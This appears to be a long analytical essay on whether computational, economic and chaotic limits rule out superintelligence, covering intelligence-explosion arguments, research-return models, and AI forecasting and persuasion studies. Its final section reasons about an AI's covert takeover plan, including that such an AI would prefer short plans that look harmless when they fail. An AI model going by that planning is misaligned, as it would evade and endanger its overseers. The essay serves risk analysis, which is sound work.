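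An agent can also outperform people who face the same computational limit. Chess and Go both become intractable as the board grows, and neither people nor machines play them perfectly. Machines still win because they only need to make fewer mistakes than their opponents. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly argues that a robot takeover would require better rules of thumb than ours rather than fast solutions to every hard problem.

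Small advantages can add up, too. Gwern compares the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, with that of Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. Based on these ratings, Komodo would score about 94% against him and, if we ignore draws, win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A firm that plans its deliveries 1% better than its rivals may increase its profit by far more than 1% if its profit margin is only a few per cent of revenue.

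Complexity theory offers some guidance on what AI will find difficult. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay called it a decent heuristic, especially when the theory covers typical cases and approximate answers. The commenter lazygraduatestudent, who studies the subject, added that many problems are hard in practice, such as predicting chaotic systems, but that this "doesn't mean AI can't kill us all".

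A superintelligence might be no better than anyone else at breaking a well-designed cipher by mathematics, but attackers can get around a cipher without solving the mathematics. Gwern describes how the American National Security Agency has done this by intercepting computers in the post to implant bugs, stealing keys, and exploiting flaws in commonly used software. An AI confined by a hard problem would also look for a way around it, so Adams's proposal is only as secure as the hardware, software and people that surround the problem.

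### Transformers and hallucination

Other proofs concern the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next word or part of a word. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that the fixed number of layers limits how much step-by-step work a transformer can do in one pass. If a widely held conjecture is right, a transformer can't reliably solve systems of linear equations in a single pass, though an ordinary program solves them easily.

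Longer reasoning removes this limit, because a model that writes out intermediate steps can read them back and continue from there. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of steps may grow as a polynomial of the input's length (its square or cube, for example), transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Their result shows that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them. A model with access to tools can also avoid the limit by writing a program and having a computer run it.

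Neither method gets around the limits that apply to all computers. Ziwei Xu and two colleagues argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model must sometimes give false answers. They list all possible models and define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan mention this among the results that build on Gödel's and Turing's work.

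The proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that a system could avoid hallucination by answering only the questions in a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to the rest. Such a system would be much less useful. But people can't answer every question correctly either, and they also have to guess or admit ignorance.

### Machines, brains and harm

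A proof of a limit on machines is reassuring only if the limit does not also apply to brains and lies below the capability at which serious harm becomes possible.

If a limit applies equally to brains, it can't rule out human-level intelligence, because people already have it. So neither the hardness results nor Xu's theorem rules out human-level AI, at least if the brain is a kind of computer. Lucas, Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith claim that brains differ from machines, but each of their arguments rests on an unproved premise. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem might limit AI without applying equally to brains, since evolution had vastly more time to produce the brain than any company has to train a model. But even a repaired version of the theorem would rule out only one way of building AI, which is learning from examples of human behaviour.

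The harm part of the test is harder to pass, because a few narrow capabilities may be enough for a catastrophe. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AI has been very successful at narrow tasks such as translation and image recognition, so their conclusion doesn't rule out a machine that copes with the world worse than a crow but excels at breaking into computers. To rule that out, a proof would have to show that machines can't acquire some ability and that serious harm depends on it, and none of these proofs includes the second step.

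## Does the absence of a limit make superintelligence likely?

Physics and mathematics seem to leave a lot of room above human level, so superintelligence is probably possible. But possible things often don't happen. Airlines stopped flying passengers faster than sound in 2003, though no law of physics required it. Step 2 of the case for danger is a forecast that AI will in fact go far beyond human level. The best-known argument for it is that AI systems will help to build better AI systems, which will in turn help to build still better ones.

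### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But this only describes what the machine could do. Its owners might not let it design anything. Or each successor might be a smaller improvement than the last, say 5% and then 1%, until the gains are too small to notice. Proof that intelligence has no upper limit would not rule out either outcome.

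### Chalmers's version

Chalmers tried to close these gaps. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence. His premises are that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

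Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which engineers have. The second premise assumes that whatever method produces AI will be easy to improve. Some methods are hard to improve. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, and Chalmers points out that better sex would not make the children more intelligent. But he expects that developers could improve a learning algorithm soon after it produced AI, and companies build AI today with machine learning.

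Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a shortage of resources. The argument would still be wrong if machines lacked the ability to design better machines, so the phrase does not excuse every possible failure, though some critics think it shifts the burden of proof.

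The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one that is another 10% more intelligent. After 49 such generations, intelligence would have grown more than a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

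If the thesis fails, progress can stall far below any ceiling. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

His evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability explains why Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Using it as evidence also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability was small.

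Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his article. He regretted that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, and said the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He also repeated a parody that a teacher had put to him at a talk in Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do. Training teachers is one of those things, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish an explosion.

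### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers lists several possible obstacles to superintelligence. People might already be near the top of the range of possible intelligences, though he finds this implausible, partly because human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of physics. More intelligent systems might be possible but too hard for people to design. Returns might also diminish, which he considers perhaps the most serious of the obstacles that concern intelligence itself.

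Self-improvement might also be confined to a few abilities. For example, AI systems might keep getting better at programming without getting much better at science or warfare. Finally, people or machines might choose not to continue, or a disaster might stop them. Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or active prevention.

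Only the first obstacle is a limit on capability. The absence of hard limits removes it and leaves the others as they were.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that explosive growth will follow. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, and he also raises four objections to it.

**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent far more on research. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would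 not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

The semiconductor figure is less discouraging than it looks. Transistor counts per chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so an eighteen-fold increase in effort means that each doubling took about 15% more effort than the last. That is expensive when companies have to find and train human researchers. But if each doubling of computing power also doubled the number of AI researchers, the available effort would grow much faster than the effort required. This assumes that AI could do all the work, including the experiments.

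**Bottlenecks.** A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work but not the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast, however large the speedup. This limit would prevent an intelligence explosion, but a decade of research could still be done in a year.

The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, packing them more densely makes them overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect slower progress in hardware. They apply less to software, where Forethought roughly estimates there are about twelve orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

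Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, performance rose roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

This last objection depends on the scale used. In chess, a fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Chalmers admits that his own argument has the same weakness, because if it works on one measure of intelligence, it fails on another, perhaps the logarithm of the first. A more useful question is how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next one, since the answer does not depend on the units of intelligence.

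### A model of self-improvement

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A common form of it is:

improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, which can serve as a rough measure of capability. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much additional labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so the percentage growth of A halves each time A doubles.

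Now suppose that AI does all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in step with A. Putting A in place of L and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down.

If β = 1, a strongly diminishing return, and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, any number of doublings will fit into about 46 months. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

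| Total gain in A | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousandfold | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| a millionfold | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| a trillionfold | 46 months | 20 years | about 860 years |

The formula has no ceiling in any of these columns. A trillionfold gain, the most Forethought's estimate allows for software, takes either under four years or most of a millennium, depending on a modest change in the returns to research. A real ceiling would eventually end growth in the fast case, but we could not use it to tell which case we are in.

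Only the difference between λ and β affects the growth rate, so λ = 0.6 with β = 0.4 gives the same result as the fast case. The result therefore doesn't require a λ above 1, a value that may seem odd because large research teams often duplicate work.

An older argument for a "speed explosion" is a more extreme version of the same model. Chalmers quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 formulation, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, because the researchers are running on the faster computers. All the doublings fit into four years. This corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so research never gets harder. Thorstad's examples are good evidence against that assumption, but they don't show that β is larger than λ.

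### Diminishing returns in a growing economy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reach a similar result for the whole economy. They use an estimate from American productivity data which implies steeply diminishing returns to research: doubling investment eventually raises the level of technology by only about 25%. But if AI can replace human workers, an economy can build new workers as well as new machines.

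Suppose doubling the stock of machines and AI workers raises output by 60%. With the 25% from better technology, doubling every input multiplies output by 1.25 × 1.6, which is 2. If machines and workers add more than 60%, output more than doubles. Each round of investment then leaves proportionally more to invest in the next, and growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Economists often assume that doubling machines and workers would double output, which is well above the 60% threshold.

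They also calculate what could happen with no new technology. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000, based on Carlsmith's best guess of how much computing the brain does. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its income could grow by more than 30% a year just by adding AI workers.

So diminishing returns to research do not rule out accelerating growth. Thorstad doesn't claim otherwise, and he notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. But Erdil and Besiroglu's result concerns economic output and assumes AI that can replace people at most or all tasks. An economy with billions of AI workers could grow explosively even if none of them were more intelligent than a person. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this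 century at about even, and caution against high confidence in that figure.

### Are the returns high enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the returns for AI. They asked whether progress has reached a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which growth speeds up without adding human researchers or chips.

The result of the model above depends on whether λ/β, the return to research, is above 1. If progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper estimates that software efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, so the return is about 1, between the fast and slow cases in the table.

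AI does not yet do all the research, so the paper's result also depends on how much research productivity rises as AI improves. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's common scale for comparing models. On the paper's figures, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in their own productivity. That is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, and according to the paper even this is very likely an overestimate. A gain of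 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

However, the threshold depends on uncertain inputs. The paper takes its tripling of software efficiency from a 2024 study, but it also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. At that rate, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the paper's estimate of 9%. A third estimate, which covers only the first stage of training, is 2.5-fold growth a year for the largest models. That would raise the threshold to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would also raise the threshold.

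The gain per point is probably increasing too, because AI that can do a researcher's work helps much more than AI that completes lines of code. METR (2026), a research organisation where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" in a note about the paper and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them. Progress would be rapid until the other process accounted for nearly all of the resources used, and then stall. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

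Experiments are a likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on. Nobody has good evidence on how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. The paper cites one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

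### Signs of acceleration

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used a stricter version of the measure and found a doubling time closer to four months, which is still faster than the seven-month rate.

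It is hard to tell whether AI progress is still speeding up. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. The Epoch Capabilities Index has not hit such a limit so far. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. But a later analysis, from September 2026, found a steady rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

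These trends don't isolate AI's effect on its own development, because companies were also adding researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that staff at the leading companies have doubled or tripled each year. This added investment alone could explain the faster progress. If a strong feedback loop were already running, Epoch's line should be curving upwards, but so far it looks straight.

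AI companies use AI much more in their research than they used to. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 in late August.

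Most of these figures measure how much AI people use or how much code they write, neither of which is the same as progress. METR tested progress more directly with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1%. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. The contest is a hard test for the reason Thorstad gives, since people had already found the easy improvements, but AI would face the same difficulty in improving the best models.

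Progress might also accelerate in some areas and not others. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every area, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. This is Chalmers's worry about programs that get better only at programming. Uneven acceleration counts against superintelligence as this report defines it, but it is less reassuring about danger, because breaking into a computer also has a clear test of success and so could be one of the abilities that accelerate.

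Forecasts differ widely, and they cover different events. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A system could do that without causing an intelligence explosion, if each successor were only slightly better than the last.

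Step 2 does not require an explosion. If companies keep adding chips and researchers, AI could pass far beyond human level at an ordinary pace, and Chalmers allows centuries for this. Thorstad's objections are weaker against this slower route because they are mainly about speed. But the slower route depends on people continuing to pay for it and permit it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers expected obstacles of this kind to matter most, and they would be just as effective if capability had no limit.

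## Are there tasks on which more intelligence stops helping?

There is a limit to how well anyone can do some tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses. If many important tasks are like this, machines might become far more intelligent than people without becoming much more capable.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives two reasons why a task can leave little room to improve on human performance. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody could do it well, however intelligent. AI Impacts investigated the hard tasks, and its main example is predicting chaotic systems.

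### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors in what we know about the present grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every hour. If a forecast starts with an error *e* and becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, it lasts for:

log₂(*E*/*e*) hours

If the error in a forecast doubles every hour, measuring an object's position to the nearest millimetre gives about ten hours before the error reaches a metre, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Instruments a thousand times more precise add only about ten more hours, and the next thousandfold improvement adds another ten. Similarly, if the computation needed to solve a problem doubles with each added item, a thousand times more computing power allows only about ten more items.

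In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 240 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one as wide as a bumper. Knowing the starting position a million times more precisely than that would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces. AI Impacts argues that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so no amount of intelligence could remove it all.

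Weather forecasting is the classic example of a task on which more intelligence eventually stops helping. According to AI Impacts, simulations of the atmosphere keep improving, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate record. An article in the Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, reports that forecasts become random after about 15 days. If both figures are right, even a perfect forecaster would extend useful forecasts by less than a week.

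Averages are often easier to predict than single events. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

Heninger goes beyond "nobody can predict this" to "nobody can be good at this". A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the calculation describes an idealised table with no player. A good player uses the flippers to trap the ball, aim and shoot again, and so rarely needs to see more than a bounce or two ahead. Heninger also says that players improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. Chaos is therefore a much bigger problem for a plan that has to run without correction than for someone who can keep watching and adjusting.

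The same distinction applies to manipulating people. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) found both chaotic and orderly processes at every scale from molecules to societies, but no clear answer on how much of human behaviour is inherently unpredictable. If much of it is, an AI could not steer a particular person precisely for years. An advertiser can't do that either, but only needs to know that a campaign will raise sales, not who will buy.

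### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known claim about ceilings near human level in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", error that no forecaster can remove because the outcome depends partly on chance. On such tasks, they wrote, "human performance is essentially near that limit".

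They made two testable predictions. The first was that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest", which is a different task from persuading someone to change an opinion. They made an exception for tasks such as chess, where they think machines win because people are slow.

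A critical reply from 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, gives the example of predicting protein shapes. Human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good reason not to assume that a task has reached its limit when experts stop improving, since they may have reached only their own. But a given protein usually folds the same way every time, whereas an election happens once and may be decided by a scandal that nobody has planned yet. We therefore have to test forecasters to find out whether they are near their limit.

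### Forecasting after 2025

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on questions set by the Forecasting Research Institute.

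The gap between AI and skilled human forecasters closed faster than some expected. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity meant the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

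On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants had forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. They scored points for being close to the right answer early and staying there. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

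One tournament is a small sample, and the winner among hundreds of entrants is probably lucky as well as skilful. It is harder to attribute three AIs in the top five to luck. But the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and *Telling the Future*, whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such placings "exhibition results". The Cup also doesn't test forecasts over several years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes a similar complaint about ForecastBench, whose resolved questions lean towards short horizons. The complaint is reasonable, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

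AI may also be weaker on conditional questions, which are the ones decision-makers most want answered. These are about how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

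Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts parity, so none of this refutes it. If people are already near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then level off, but if they are far below it, AI should keep improving. The two theories make the same prediction until AI has had time to pull ahead, and by late 2026 it had had hardly any time to do so.

Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks there may be very little room left to improve forecasting. In that study, markets in which people bet on football games and film takings beat simple statistical models by only 3–6%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately make their games hard to predict, using salary caps and draft rules to keep teams evenly matched. In geopolitics, professional forecasters beat a simple baseline by 0.13 Brier points, compared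 with 0.04 for the sports markets.

Astral Codex Ten then makes a rough guess at the ceiling, on a scale where an average person scores 0 and perfect foresight 100. The blog puts professional superforecasters at about 35 and the best human team at 40 to 50. Each row of the table assumes that the best possible AI would improve on people by as much as some earlier advance. The last column gives the average forecast such an AI would make for an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%.

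| Assumed size of the advance | Best possible score | Forecast when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional superforecasters to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| From top human chess players to the best programs | 85 | 62% |

These are analogies, and the blog's author admits that some of the conversions between scales are rough. He or she puts the probability that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. I find it hard to dismiss how ordinary even the most optimistic row looks. In that row, the best possible forecaster would still be unsure about most close questions.

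### Persuasion after 2025

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with the control group.

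| Persuaders | Number | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They may have improved slightly, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who began opposed to the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with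 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

The AI's lead came from speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 without them. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

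This supports both sides a little. Message for message, the AI argued no better than a coached champion, as we would expect if people are near a ceiling on the quality of short written arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor had also already made an exception for tasks where machines win by speed. But a voter persuaded by the number of arguments has still changed her mind, even if no single argument was better than a person's.

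More claims also seem to bring diminishing returns. Roughly tripling them, from 12 to 37, added 4.2 points. If the same pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in a single conversation, and few people would read them all. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

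But giving away a few pence is not acting against one's self-interest in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant. In their essay, they had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events are already falsifying both of their predictions, and cites suicides linked to chatbots. If chatbots did contribute to those deaths, AI can persuade some vulnerable people to do terrible harm to themselves. That is alarming, but the cases don't show whether AI does this better than trained people, which is what the prediction was about.

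Narayanan has also made a broader claim that is less well supported. On an Electronic Frontier Foundation podcast, he said that AI would not become much better than professionals at most tasks, and gave persuasive writing as an example of a task where people have reached the ceiling. A system that beats every group of experts shows that those experts were below the ceiling, at least in text conversations between strangers. It doesn't show how far below, since the AI might be close to the ceiling itself. Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have replied to the 2026 results on forecasting or persuasion.

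### Marginal returns to intelligence

Most large projects combine many tasks and need other things besides intelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, using the economic concept of marginal returns. The marginal return to something is how much output rises when you add a little more of it and keep everything else fixed. For example, a second surgeon in an operating theatre may help a great deal, but a tenth mostly gets in the way.

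Amodei identified several things that would limit a system that already had plenty of intelligence. Biological experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Some fields lack data, as when particle physicists need a bigger accelerator. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable, laws and habits slow progress, and some things are physically impossible. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because intelligence can find ways around the other constraints over time, such as designing experiments that need fewer animals or less time.

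The benefit of more intelligence depends on the period over which people measure it. A brilliant biologist can do little to speed up this week's cell culture, but over ten years she might invent a method that makes the culture unnecessary.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody has worked out how hard it is to build radical technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft, and that a shortage of excellent workers may not be what is holding them back. It is responding to writers who expect a huge population of superhuman AIs to develop such technologies within a year or two. Epoch does consider it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research.

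Epoch proposes that researchers pick one technology, specify how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimate how long they would take to build it. This doesn't require predicting how a superintelligence thinks. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build the technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Finding that they couldn't would tell us less, because smarter ones might still succeed.

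Such estimates have worked before. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get one there but gunpowder could not. Epoch concedes that it chose its successes and that a full list of failures might look much worse. It names only one recent estimate that builds in assumptions about AI, in which Damon Binder finds that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its solar power in weeks. If he is right, the physical world might delay such an economy less than Amodei's list suggests, at least in energy.

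### Advantage over rivals

The success of some dangerous acts depends on absolute performance. Whether an engineered pathogen spreads, for example, doesn't depend on how well rival designers do. Other acts are contests, such as winning an election, making money in a market or breaking into a defended network. In a contest, as in chess, a ceiling on performance matters only if it keeps the AI from getting ahead of its opponents.

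Small leads add up in betting as they do in chess. A gambler who wins 54% of even-money bets and stakes 8% of their money each time will typically have about 25 times their starting money after a thousand bets, despite losing 46% of them. This assumes that others keep accepting the bets. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI forecaster would earn.

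An AI can't gain a large lead on tasks where the best possible performance is close to what humans already achieve. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful one, and when two armies both fail to foresee a storm, neither is better prepared for it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, no AI will ever predict elections much better than a good human team does.

An AI that is no better than a person at a task can still do it faster and more often. A prediction from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the AI forecasting company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For the price of one human forecast, a government or a criminal could buy thousands from the AI. The persuasion experiments measured single conversations, but an AI could hold millions at once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it would still have to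 reach people and hold their attention. Most of their participants were paid to converse for about a quarter of an hour.

People opposing an AI may have AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds that in chess, a person and a program together were once thought to be stronger than a program alone, but that since about 2013 the person has added nothing. If people add nothing, comparing AI with people using AI amounts to comparing two AIs, and the people are safe only if theirs is good enough and on their side.

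*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over. That seems right for contests where the AI can watch what happens and adjust. Chaos may give more protection against a secret plan that has to work the first time. If such a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 12% chance. More intelligence could raise the odds of each step, but only as far as the world is predictable, and a failed attempt might alert the people it was meant to surprise. An AI that understood this would presumably prefer plans with fewer steps, or ones that look harmless when they fail.

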